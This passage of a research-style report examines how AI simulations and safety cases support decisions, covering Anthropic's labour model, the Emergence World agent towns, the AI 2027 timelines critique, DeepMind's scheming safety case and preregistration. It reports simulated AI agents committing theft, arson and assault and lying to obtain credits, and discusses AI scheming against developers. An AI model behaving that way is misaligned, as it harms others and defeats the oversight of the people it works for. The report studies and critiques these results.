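Anthropic names 18 economists who commented on an early draft, including Acemoglu and several others whose research the model uses. It says it did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, so the list is not evidence that they agree.

The comments did lead to important changes. Several reviewers pointed out that AI could raise the return on capital, so that its owners receive more of the gains, and several noted that wages in exposed occupations could diverge from the rest. The model now includes both effects. Without the effect on capital returns, the average wage in the extreme scenario would end up 30.1% above the no-AI path instead of 9.7%.

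Other criticisms remain open. The model doesn't follow individual workers, so it gives only a coarse picture of how much losing a job hurts them. Some reviewers considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. More than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Anthropic doesn't say which reviewers held these views or publish their comments, so readers can't judge how strongly each reviewer objected.

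The paper gives all the equations and the order in which to solve them, but does not mention releasing the code. An economist could rebuild the model from these, though the model has 44 equations for every simulated month. Most readers will have to rely on the interactive page.

### Emergence World

Emergence AI, a company that sells AI agents (programs that carry out long series of actions on their own), published a simulation called *Emergence World* in May 2026 (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026). Its inhabitants represent AI agents rather than people. The researchers wanted to see how agents behave when they live together for weeks, which a short test of a single agent can't show.

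The simulation consisted of five copies of a town with more than 40 locations, each with ten agents, and ran for 15 days. Agents had roles such as engineer or conflict mediator, kept diaries, and could choose from more than 120 actions. They needed energy to survive, and they could pass laws at the town hall with 70% of the vote. The rules prohibited violence, theft and arson, but the agents were able to commit all three. Four of the towns each used a different language model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four models.

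The outcomes below combine the paper's figures with crime totals from Emergence AI's announcement, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Crimes are punches, thefts and arson. Deceptions are statements that the researchers confirmed were false by checking the town's records.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
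| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 | 12 |

Only the language model varied between the towns. The researchers used the same energy rules, roles, prompts and list of possible actions in each one, but they could have chosen different ones. A more generous energy rule, for example, might have saved the agents in the GPT-5-mini town, who died within a week because they didn't do enough to obtain energy. Different prompts might also have changed how the models ranked, since the layout of a persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

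Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without giving a number, and report one representative run for each town. They say the numbers varied between runs but the overall pattern was always the same. That consistency is weaker evidence if "several" means three, because a town that collapses in only 70% of runs would still collapse in all three about a third of the time. A gap between 0 and 683 crimes is unlikely to be due to chance, but readers can't tell which smaller differences are real without knowing how much the runs varied.

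The ranking also depends on what one counts. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. In most of these, agents begged for credits by claiming to have run out when they still had some. The researchers excluded another 11 cases that were part of experiments the agents had declared. The Claude town ran for the full 15 days, however, while the Grok town died out within four, and the two had about the same number of deceptions per day.

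The researchers used a language model to flag suspicious statements and, to their credit, checked the flags against the records. In the mixed town, only 12 of the 28 flags were correct. The model had classed some true reports of theft as fabrications. Publishing the unchecked flags would have more than doubled the number of deceptions reported for the mixed town.

### How the announcement changed the findings

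Emergence AI began its list of implications with the finding that Claude agents that were peaceful among themselves "adopted coercive tactics like intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. This suggested that a safe agent can learn bad behaviour from others.

According to the paper's breakdown by agent, the mixed town's two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. One of them, Kade, committed all three (two thefts and a punch). The count excludes intimidation, which the announcement's claim includes, but three acts by one agent in one reported run are weak evidence of learning.

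The largest change was an improvement among the Grok agents, whose crimes made up 4.6% of their actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed one. The rate for Gemini agents also fell, from 5.3% to 4.2%. Akkil and colleagues report these improvements alongside the slight deterioration in Claude, but the announcement's list of implications mentions only the deterioration. Someone could have used the same data to claim that living in a mixed town makes AI agents behave better, which would have been equally premature.

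The announcement and the paper also differ on whether anyone could intervene in time. The announcement warns that agent societies reach sudden tipping points, so monitoring them and stepping in may be too slow. According to the paper, the towns had already clearly diverged within the first week, which makes early warning a realistic goal.

Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime in the mixed town levelled off because the behaviour had run its course or because the agents had begun to restrain each other. The announcement is more helpful, because it mentions that seven of the ten agents had died. They included Mira, who had cast the deciding vote for her own removal. She and another Gemini agent, Flora, had committed 91% of the crimes in the paper's breakdown, so losing even one of them could explain much of the change. That breakdown adds up to 237 crimes, while the announcement gives 352,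 and it isn't clear why they differ.

Both documents say that the results aren't causal claims about the models. But the paper treats a high crime count as "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions", which is a causal claim. The announcement ends by arguing that future AI systems need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning safeguards that engineers have mathematically proved correct. The simulations can't show whether such safeguards would have helped, because all five towns lacked them, though the advice may well be good.

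### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a story about very rapid progress in AI. The AI Futures team, which wrote it, supported it with a model that estimates when AI will reach certain abilities. The model doesn't simulate AI's effects on society, but it is a useful comparison because the team wants people to take the dangers of AI seriously. That aim, if it affected the model at all, would have pushed the estimates towards earlier dates.

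titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the model in detail. titotal is a computational physicist who writes on forums under that name and claims no special expertise in AI. The program was short, at around 300 lines, as *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* notes without counting this as a fault.

Much of the criticism concerns the shape of the curve chosen for growth in the model's *time horizon* for AI. The time horizon is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Under exponential growth, it doubles at regular intervals, while under superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

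Suppose, as an invented example, that AI can now do one-hour tasks and that this time horizon first doubles in six months. Reaching tasks of 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person, requires 11 doublings. These take about five and a half years if each takes six months, but less than three and a half years if each takes 10% less time than the last. In the second case, the horizon becomes infinite after five years, because the doubling times (6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … months) never add up to more than 60 months.

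The accelerating curve also makes the forecast less sensitive to evidence about how capable AI is today. If the starting horizon turned out to be one minute instead of one hour, the 2,000-hour date would move back by almost three years with regular doublings, but by only about nine months with the accelerating curve.

The team made the probability of superexponential growth an input, so anyone with the code could change it. *The practical value of flawed models*, an essay responding to titotal, reports that its author had earlier set this probability to about zero because the assumption looked suspicious. But the author also admits missing how strange the curve was and several other problems that titotal found. Although having the code made the assumption easy to switch off, understanding what was wrong with it took much longer.

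Other readers disagreed about how serious the faults were. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views on how closely a model's calculations and graphs should match past data, and finds titotal's standard too strict in places. One commenter on the critique found it illuminating that some of the most important inputs had no error bars, but had little sympathy for the complaint that the team had guessed some values. Another had made a separate forecast from published measurements of time horizons, with a median of 2030 and a less than 10% chance for 2027, and thought far fewer of titotal's criticisms applied to it.

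The AI Futures team replied that its model was imperfect but the least bad one available, and that publishing it had shown readers where the dates came from and allowed people like titotal to criticise it. They also asked what better model titotal would use. titotal held that a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a successful test against data before anyone bases decisions on it. These positions are compatible, since the least bad model can be worth publishing without being good enough to act on.

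The exchange was unusually cooperative. Eli Lifland, one of the team, checked titotal's article for errors before it appeared. He had already released an updated model in June 2025, which titotal thought dealt with some of the objections but left most standing. The team has continued to revise its forecasts, and in its April 2026 update, a changed requirement helped to move a median forecast. Someone who sees only the new date could mistake the effect of such a change for news about AI.

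### Which disclosures exposed the weak points

The most useful disclosure differed between the three simulations. For Anthropic's model, it was the equations and the list of parameters. A reader can use these to show by hand that the fixed elasticity hardly affects GDP but prevents cognitive employment from growing. The interactive page is less useful because it shows cognitive jobs declining at every setting without showing why.

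Anthropic published a robustness check that reversed one of its own findings by showing that wages depend on capital supply. Without that check, outsiders would have had to suspect that input and rebuild the model to test it. The choice of which inputs to vary therefore matters, because a team could publish several reassuring checks and leave out the one that reverses a finding.

For Emergence World, the breakdown by agent was the most informative, because a total for the mixed town would have been consistent with Claude agents turning to crime in large numbers. Emergence AI has also released its prompts, settings and detailed logs, so outsiders can recount the crimes or apply a different definition of deception. But the logs it lists are from the representative runs, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether those runs were representative, which is the main uncertainty about the study.

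The *AI 2027* team released working code, which let critics change an assumption and rerun the model. The resulting scrutiny was probably the fullest test any of the three models received from outsiders. It depended on a critic willing to spend a lot of spare time on it and on authors who answered questions.

None of these disclosures shows which settings a team tried and abandoned before publishing. Equations and code describe the final version, and reviewers usually see a draft that already has results. Emergence AI could partly fill this gap by releasing the logs of its other runs. For a model like Anthropic's, outsiders would need a record of the parameter values the team considered, which the team would have to start keeping before it saw any results.

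## What a simulation can support in a safety decision

Anthropic, Emergence AI and the *AI 2027* team published their models to inform a debate. A company that cites a simulation to justify releasing a product needs it to meet a higher standard, because people will act on the result. How high that standard should be depends on what the company claims.

### A small safety case

Suppose the chatbot company sets the persuasion rate p at 2.6%, and its simulation shows the rumour about postal votes reaching about 8% of adults. The limit is 10%, so the company wants to go ahead and writes a safety case. Its core would look like this:

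- **Claim:** releasing the chatbot will not lead more than 10% of adults to believe the rumour.
- **Argument:** at a persuasion rate of 2.6% the rumour stops at about 8%, and the simulated country resembles the real one closely enough for the same to happen there.
- **Evidence:** the simulation's output, an experiment in which 26 of 1,000 contacts persuaded the listener, and a check that the model reproduces the spread of an earlier rumour.

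Engineers would first ask what the words in the claim mean. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, gives the example of a claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Hawkins specifies which pump, what counts as routine and what counts as adequate, then splits the claim into one for each hazard. The chatbot company would likewise have to define who counts as believing the rumour and say whether the 10% includes people who would have believed it anyway.

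The simulation shows only that a rate of 2.6% leads to a total of 8%, which follows from the equations. The release also depends on the real rate, p, being below about 2.63%, where the total crosses the limit. The experiment can't establish this, because 1,000 contacts leave a margin of error of about one percentage point.

A manager who reads "our simulation puts the figure at 8%" does not see that premise. If the safety case stated it as a separate claim, a reviewer could compare it with the experiment and reject it within minutes. The premise is harder to write down for a language-model population, where it would be something like "these simulated citizens, with their personas in prose, change their minds as readily as real people do".

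Published safety cases have similar gaps. Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. A team led by Stephen Barrett reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). DeepMind's argument relied partly on the premise that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind described its support for this premise as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short analogy. They also found counterexamples, such as the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, without anyone hiding anything.

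The reviewers could attack the premise because DeepMind had stated it, and they praised the paper for being unusually explicit. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research.

### Five jobs for a simulation

Every model contains simplifications that are strictly false, such as the assumption that everybody has ten contacts a week. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) borrow a test from the philosopher Catherine Elgin and ask whether a simplification is true enough for the decision at hand. A spread model that passes this test for one decision can fail it for another.

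| Job | Example | What has to be true of the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Show that a harm is possible | "The rumour could reach a third of adults." | The evidence doesn't exclude the values used. |
| Rank interventions | "Fact-checking works better than limiting posts." | The ranking is the same at all plausible values. |
| Bound a risk from above | "It will stay under 10% if these ceilings hold." | The real values are below the ceilings. |
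| Estimate its size | "It will reach about 8%." | The values are close to the real ones. |
| Rule it out | "It will stay under 10%." | No realistic values or circumstances break the limit. |

The company can show that a harm is possible with a single run in which it happens, as long as the process in the model could occur among real people. If the rumour spreads in a run with p at 3%, that refutes the claim that it can't spread, even if nobody has validated the 3%, because the experiment doesn't exclude that value. But with enough free parameters, almost any product can look dangerous in some run, so such a result is a good reason to measure p more carefully but not, by itself, to ban the chatbot.

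A simulation can rank measures correctly even when its parameters are far off, but not always. The two versions of the spread model, one with 10 contacts a week and one with 30, fitted the earlier rumour equally well. Fact-checking that makes believers fall silent after three weeks instead of four stops the rumour in both. Removing three contacts a week works slightly better than fact-checking in the first version but fails in the second, so the company can't tell from the data which of these measures is better. Halving everyone's contacts works better than fact-checking in both versions, because it halves the reproduction number R while fact-checking cuts it by a quarter. The company could rely on that ranking without knowing p.

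An upper bound on the rumour's reach also doesn't require the true value of p, and the company can sometimes enforce part of the bound itself, for example by limiting access. Suppose good data show that p is at most 1.25%, which keeps R at or below 0.5, and the company gives access to only one million of the fifty million adults. Even if the chatbot persuades every user, the rumour reaches only about 4% of adults, or about 7% in the network with unequal contacts.

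That apparently comfortable result assumes that the million users are spread evenly across the population. If they all belong to the well-connected tenth, the total is about 11%. The company could limit access to half a million people, which would keep the total near 8% even with the worst choice of users. The reliability of a bound depends on how thoroughly the company searches for bad cases, and the company has an interest in stopping early.

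An estimate of 8% has no such margin. If p is slightly wrong, the estimate is wrong too, so the company would need to validate its parameters. Ruling the harm out requires more than validated parameters, because the claim also covers circumstances that nobody simulated. Boeing's assumptions about pilots failed in this way when crews faced several alarms at once. If a press release states a bound but omits the ceilings it depends on, the bound becomes a claim that the harm has been ruled out, though nobody has done the extra work to support that claim.

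Ye and colleagues sort claims based on language-model simulations into three levels, and want stricter robustness checks at each successive level. Exploratory claims point out a possibility, such as that a rumour could spread. Even for these, they want evidence that the result doesn't come from a single prompt, random seed or model. Mechanism claims explain why something happens, such as that a few well-connected people keep the rumour alive. Policy claims evaluate an intervention or inform a decision, so the other four jobs in the table involve policy claims once a release depends on them.

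This puts ranking interventions at the strictest level, even though ranking needs less precise parameters than an estimate does. The strictness makes sense for language-model populations because the layout of a persona can change how agents behave, which might change which intervention ranks first. Passing the checks still wouldn't show that the persuasion rate is right.

Claims can also move up a level without anyone deciding they should. Luo and colleagues warn that a provisional simulation can gain authority once it enters the policy record, until later modellers use its output as a baseline for calibrating their own. Inside the company, an analyst might write a memo on whether the rumour could spread at all, using 8% as an illustration, and a year later the release report might cite that figure as an estimate.

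### The value of one favourable run

How much a "safe" simulation result should change a reader's opinion depends on how much more likely that result is if the chatbot is safe than if it isn't. Suppose any one configuration of the simulation shows "safe" with probability 0.6 if the chatbot is safe and 0.1 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities, called the *likelihood ratio*, is 6. A reader who initially thinks the chatbot is 50% likely to be safe has odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 6 gives 6 to 1, or about 86%.

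That calculation assumes that the company chose the configuration in advance and ran it once. If it instead ran 20 independent configurations and reported the best, the published chart could be identical. A safe chatbot would almost certainly produce at least one "safe" result, but a dangerous one would also do so 88% of the time, as calculated earlier. The ratio falls to 1 / 0.88, or about 1.14, so the reader should raise the probability that the chatbot is safe from 50% to only about 53%.

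Readers often don't know whether a company ran its simulation once or searched for parameters that produced a "safe" chart. If they consider both equally likely, the chance of seeing a "safe" chart is 0.8 for a safe chatbot and about 0.49 for a dangerous one. The ratio is about 1.6, which raises their probability that the chatbot is safe to 62%. A company that honestly ran its simulation once therefore loses most of the credit for it because it can't prove that it didn't search.

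Publishing all 20 results would restore the information. On average, 12 would show "safe" if the chatbot is safe and 2 if it isn't. Seven or more "safe" results would favour safety, and six or fewer would favour danger. If only one came out "safe", the 20 results together would be overwhelming evidence against release, but the company could truthfully publish that one run as a reassuring chart. Runs that share data or a language model provide weaker evidence for safety or danger.

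By the same arithmetic, selective reporting weakens the evidence even more when a campaign group is looking for an alarming result. With these probabilities, a single run shows "dangerous" 90% of the time if the chatbot is dangerous and 40% of the time if it is safe. One run fixed in advance raises a reader's belief in danger from 50% to about 69%. If the group reports the worst of 20 runs, the result is almost no evidence of danger, because a safe chatbot would also produce at least one alarming run more than 99.9% of the time.

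The reasoning above assumes the values 0.6 and 0.1. Researchers could estimate them by applying the method to many products whose effects are known, but no such record exists for persuasion across a country. The ratio could be far below 6 even for a single run. If the team has fixed p at 2% on weak evidence, the rumour dies out in the simulation whether or not the real chatbot is safe. The ratio is then 1, so the result is no evidence either way about the chatbot's safety.

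The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case also asked whether each test result was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They declined to publish numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably show exceptional stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth once deployed. A chatbot company's evidence would probably also support claims about the simulated country more strongly than claims about the real one.

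### Safety cases and confirmation bias

People who write a safety case know what it is supposed to conclude before they start. Hawkins recounts that Nancy Leveson, whose papers on safety cases include *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), criticises them for encouraging confirmation bias, in which people look for evidence that fits their conclusion and tend to ignore the rest. The pressure to reach the expected conclusion grows when they write the safety case after finishing the product, because they can no longer easily change the design.

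The best-known example is a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230. In 2006 fuel leaked onto a hot pipe and the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case that took the manufacturers four years and cost more than £400,000. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry report, blames "a widespread assumption by those involved that the Nimrod was 'safe anyway'", in a passage quoted by the London Review of Books in *Normalisation of Deviance*. People assumed this because the aircraft had flown for 30 years.

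Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the manufacturers had left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the Nimrod. Few of the people who flew or maintained the aircraft knew that its safety case existed. He describes military safety cases as "self-fulfilling prophesies" that tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. A chatbot company whose earlier products caused no visible trouble could accept a figure of 8% just as easily.

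Haddon-Cave nevertheless considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He proposed calling them "Risk Cases" to focus attention on managing hazards instead of assuming safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also defend the method. They reject some objections as resting on false premises, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible.

Hawkins's remedy is for the argument's writers to look for challenges after each step, before they go on to the next. A *rebuttal* is evidence that a claim is false, such as a similar chatbot that did spread a rumour widely. An *undercutting* challenge attacks the support for a claim but leaves open whether the claim is true, for example by pointing out that the 1,000 contacts in the chatbot case involved paid volunteers. The writers would then have to find better data, weaken the claim, or explain why payment makes no difference.

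This method would have exposed the premise about p, provided someone was willing to raise it. But authors who write their own objections can choose the ones they know how to answer. Hawkins's insulin pump example shows how the method works but doesn't test whether it reduces bias. Hobbs (2015) is pessimistic in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of such bias.

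AI researchers have taken up the same idea. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case wrote three *counter-cases*, which are complete arguments for why the safety case fails. In one, they argue that testing how a model behaves in particular tasks can't establish that it lacks a dangerous ability. That objection applies at least as strongly to a simulation, which involves no observation of the real public.

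Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, see a more basic problem. Most safety cases proposed for advanced AI are made at release and argue that the system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers argue from the decisions they made throughout the design, with testing as one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues fear that unless AI companies do the same, they will produce "paper safety", documents that approve what the company has already decided. Simulations can also be used this way if they are run too late. Before the design is final, a bad result can still lead to a change, such as a chatbot that avoids volunteering political claims, but a week before launch it is easier for the company to change the simulation than the product.

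A safety case also does little good if the person who signs it doesn't understand it. Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. For example, a manager approving the chatbot could reasonably be asked what happens to the 8% if p turns out to be 3%, and isn't ready to sign without knowing that it rises to 31%. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests of this kind but have not yet tried them on anyone.

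### The rule for medical devices

Makers of medical devices have had to work out how much validation a model needs. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers set out an approach in its 2018 standard V&V 40 (verification and validation), and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on it in guidance from November 2023. The maker first states the question it wants to answer and exactly how it will use the model to answer it. It then judges *model influence*, which is how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and *decision consequence*, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do. Together these make up the model's risk, and the higher the risk, the stronger the evidence of credibility has to be.

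For example, suppose a company models the flow of blood through a new pump to check whether it damages blood cells. If the company will also test the pump with real blood, the model has limited influence on the decision, and modest validation may be enough. If the model replaces that test and patients will depend on the pump for months, the company must provide much stronger validation, including close agreement with experiments under similar conditions.

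The rule would require very different levels of validation for two uses of the chatbot simulation. If the company uses it to choose which of three warning labels to try first in an experiment with real users, a mistake does little harm and will show up in the experiment. If the simulation is the main reason for a nationwide release before an election, both influence and consequence are high, and the unvalidated 2.6% is far from enough to support the decision. The company then has two honest options. It can validate the model, or it can rely on it less, for instance by releasing the chatbot to a small group and measuring what people believe.

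One weakness of the rule is that the company proposes the ratings itself, so it could describe its simulation as "supporting evidence" to keep the influence rating low. A simple check is whether anyone would still approve the release if the safety case left out the simulation. If not, the simulation's influence is high.

The comparison with medicine also has limits. The FDA wrote its guidance for models based on physics or known mechanisms, and excluded purely data-driven ones such as machine learning. A pump maker can check a simulation by running blood through a real pump in a laboratory, but a chatbot company can't run a comparable experiment on a country. The rule sets how much credibility a simulation needs, but doesn't guarantee that the company can achieve it. For some decisions, there may be no available simulation that qualifies.

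AI has no agreed equivalent. DeepMind's reviewers looked for an analysis of how rigorous the safety case had to be, given the harm at stake, and found none. They assessed this themselves, based on how severe the harm could be, how widely the company might use the model and how well people could control it, and concluded that the case needed to be highly rigorous.

### What developers' thresholds cover

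The 10% limit in the chatbot example is invented, and real developers' frameworks contain nothing quite like it. The closest is the harmful manipulation threshold in DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm reasonably expected to result. DeepMind classes this as misuse, and the framework's reviewers point out that it doesn't cover the structural risks DeepMind describes elsewhere, which arise when many agents interact. A rumour that the chatbot starts and ordinary people pass on would fit under structural risks at least as well as under misuse.

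In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would address the risk through product rules, such as limits on political campaigning. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research, but not for persuasion. None of the three companies' 2025 frameworks set a limit on job losses.

Existing thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, and the EU's code of practice requires the same of its risk tiers. Developers test these abilities on the model itself or in experiments with people, so a simulated population can't show that a model is below such a threshold. DeepMind's wording also requires a judgement about whether strong manipulation would lead to harm on a severe scale, and a simulation could contribute to that judgement. A run that shows severe harm is possible might justify extra safeguards as a precaution.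 Concluding that the model is below the threshold would take more evidence, because the company would have to rule the harm out.

Even a validated simulation of opinion would give its result in the wrong units for judging severe harm. DeepMind has described severe harm as incidents that significantly harm humanity. Its reviewers needed a more definite threshold and used losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The spread model gives a percentage of believers. Converting five million people's distrust of postal voting into money or lives would require assumptions about how many of them stay at home on election day, how many turn violent and how much a disputed result costs. Each assumption adds a behavioural parameter supported by less data than p.

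## Preregistering a simulation

A company can use *preregistration* to show that it didn't search for a favourable result, as researchers in medicine and psychology already do. A team records its methods, parameters and decision rules with a third party before it knows the results, and anyone can later compare the plan with the report. However, simulations often take so little effort to run that a team can look at the results first and write the plan afterwards, which is rarely a problem in drug trials.

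### A protocol for the chatbot

For the rumour about postal votes, a protocol could look like this. The entries are invented, and a real protocol would be much longer.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | If the company releases the chatbot nationwide, will more than 10% of adults come to believe the rumour, including those who would have believed it anyway? |
| Model version | The spread model in the attached code, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
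| Parameter ranges | Persuasion rate of 1.6% to 3.6% (experiment with 1,000 contacts); 7 to 13 contacts a week (contact diaries); 3 to 5 weeks of talking about the rumour (survey about an earlier rumour) |
| Scenarios | An ordinary year; an election year; and, as the worst plausible case, an election year in which the best-connected tenth of adults adopt the chatbot first and fact-checkers don't react |
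| Number of runs | 2,500 for each scenario, each with fresh random values from the parameter ranges |
| Outcome measure | Share of adults whom the rumour has persuaded by the time it stops spreading |
| Decision rule | Release only if, in every scenario, at most 5% of runs end above 10% |
| Deviations | A dated log of every later change, with the reason and the results with and without it |

The fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. If a language model simulates the public, the team also has to name the model's exact dated version, attach every prompt, and settle details that seem too small to mention. Cummins lists several, such as whether the model is limited to its few most likely next words and whether researchers later rescale its scores to match known averages.

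The number of runs matters because chance affects each one. If a fraction q of all possible runs would end above the limit, the fraction that a team sees in n runs has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). When q is near 5%, this is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.4 with 2,500. Suppose q is actually 8%, so the company ought to hold the chatbot back. With 100 runs, the chatbot would pass about 18% of the time. If the team could make five attempts, each with new random numbers, the chatbot would pass at least once about 63% of the time. With 2,500 runs, it would practically never pass.

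The decision rule also determines who benefits from poor data. The sponsor of a drug trial usually hopes to find an effect, which poor data make harder to detect, whereas an AI developer hopes to find no harm. If the rule held the chatbot back only when the evidence of harm was statistically significant, poor data would help the developer. Under the rule in the table, poor data on persuasion widen the parameter range, which pushes more runs above the limit.

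The company can tell without running the simulation that this protocol would stop the release. The total crosses 10% when the persuasion rate is about 2.63%, close to the middle of the range, so roughly half the runs in an ordinary year would fail. The honest response is to get better data. If a study of about 1,350 contacts found a rate of 2%, the chance that the real rate exceeds 2.63% would be just under 5%. That would be enough for an ordinary year if the other two parameters were certain, but not for the worst case. The company could also quietly narrow the ranges until the chatbot passes, and then register the protocol.

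### A useless method that looked superior

*Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Kook and Reeve, 2022) shows how far a team can skew its results when it has no recorded plan. The paper covers simulations that statisticians use to compare prediction methods. They generate artificial data, for which they know the right answers, and see which method predicts best.

Pawel and colleagues invented AINET, a modification of an established method called the elastic net. They had no reason to expect it to predict better on the data they planned to generate. They registered a protocol for comparing AINET with four established methods under 128 sets of conditions, then ran the simulation. AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net and no better than logistic regression, the simplest of the four.

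They then departed from the protocol in three steps. First they altered the artificial data, making most variables irrelevant and adding a non-linear effect, and found conditions in which AINET beat logistic regression. AINET still had hardly any advantage over the elastic net, so they dropped the elastic net from the comparison. Finally they reported only the conditions with little data relative to the number of variables, where AINET looked best. As a result, a method with no expected benefit appeared to beat its competitors. The researchers also gave a plausible justification for each omission, for example that journals want concise papers, or that a team could say afterwards that it had designed AINET for data with many variables.

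This demonstration shows what is possible but not how often it happens. Pawel and colleagues list 20 questionable practices, including searching for the random seed (the number that starts the computer's random sequence) that gives the best result. A reviewer can notice that a competing method is missing, but without a protocol written beforehand, nobody outside the team can know that it switched its measure of success. Simulations of society are harder to police because, unlike a statistician working with artificial data, the modeler doesn't know the right answers.

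### Running first and registering afterwards

Pawel and colleagues concede that a required protocol can't stop researchers from trying things until they get the result they want, and only then writing and registering the protocol. This is easy because simulators can generate new data at any time, as the Center for Open Science's *Introducing the Simulation Studies Preregistration Template* points out.

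A drug company can't easily run a secret trial before the official one, because it would need patients, hospitals and years. The chatbot company can run the spread model thousands of times in an afternoon. Suppose it finds a configuration that gives 8%, registers it and then runs it again. With the same code and seed, the second run reproduces the first exactly, and the company can truthfully say that it followed its protocol. A reader who takes the registration as proof that the company chose the configuration before seeing the result is worse off than one who had never heard of the registration.

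### Adding something the company couldn't rehearse

A company that secretly runs its simulation before preregistering it can learn the result only if the secret run includes everything that the registered run will include. The promising remedies therefore add something to the registered run that the company didn't have when it wrote the protocol.

One such ingredient is data. A research institute that has tracked three earlier rumours might give the company the records of two and keep the third. The company registers its model and its prediction, and the institute then compares the prediction with the third record. Rehearsal wouldn't help the company much, provided it gets one attempt and the rumour isn't in the training data of any language model it uses. But the test can be too easy. If the third rumour were an ordinary one, the versions of the spread model with 10 and 30 contacts a week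 would both pass. The institute should keep back a rumour that spread under unusual conditions, such as a time when the network had limited sharing. Even then, a pass is better evidence about human gossip than about a new chatbot.

The institute could also ask outside experts to set the parameter ranges after the company has submitted its code. This stops the company from choosing the persuasion rate, the parameter that affects the result most. This is less secure than holding back data, because the company has read the same literature as the experts and can roughly guess their ranges. It can then adjust the network or the scenarios so that the model looks safe across those ranges. Whoever appoints the experts also influences the result, so the company shouldn't appoint them.

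A neater solution for simulations that use language models is to preregister them for a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a study that first tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models from four companies. On 25 March 2026 the researchers registered the data, configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds, and committed to running everything on future models. They ran the confirmatory test on the first eligible release, Grok 4.20, and used five later models to check whether the result persisted. The chatbot company could do the same by using a competitor's next model to simulate the public, and new models appear so often that the wait would be short. The company could still pick a configuration that looks safe with today's models and hope it looks safe with the next one, but GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek reacted so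 differently to a bullet list that this would be a gamble. The method doesn't work for a rule-based model, which has no next version to wait for.

Running the registered simulation on a third party's computers proves that the published result came from the registered code. This rules out fabrication, but the company can still run the simulation on its own machines before registering it. The arrangement is more useful when the third party also holds something the company lacks, such as the data or the random seed. Having the third party draw the seed after registration is easy, but it only prevents the company from choosing a favorable sequence of random numbers.

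Run logs would expose a search directly if they were complete. Simulating a population of language models takes a lot of computing, so secret runs would leave traces in bills and server records, but the spread model fits in a spreadsheet, and nobody would find a trial run on an analyst's laptop. Logs would still discourage some searches, because an analyst can drift towards a convenient parameter and feel honest throughout, whereas leaving twelve runs out of a log presented as complete is a lie that many such analysts wouldn't tell.

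Review of the protocol before any run has a similar weakness, because reviewers can't tell whether the company has already rehearsed. But if they insist on a different network or a harsher scenario, the rehearsed result no longer applies. If the changes make the official run as good as a new, independent try, the dangerous chatbot's chance of passing falls from 88%, which it had after 20 tries, back to 10%. Correcting only the wording leaves it at 88%.

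Particle physicists keep analysts from knowing which way their choices push the result, and Pawel and colleagues recommend this *blinding* for simulations too. One group could generate the simulated conversations, with and without the chatbot, and another could write the rules for counting believers without knowing which conversations included the chatbot. Blinding protects choices made after the conversations are generated, such as how to treat unclear answers, but it doesn't stop the first group from choosing a convenient persuasion rate.

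### Building freely, then freezing

Modellers can fairly object that nobody can foresee every problem in a simulation, and that a team that can't change its model after seeing it go wrong will publish a bad one. A badly worded instruction might make all the simulated citizens fall silent in the third round, for example, and it would be absurd to keep it just because the team had registered it.

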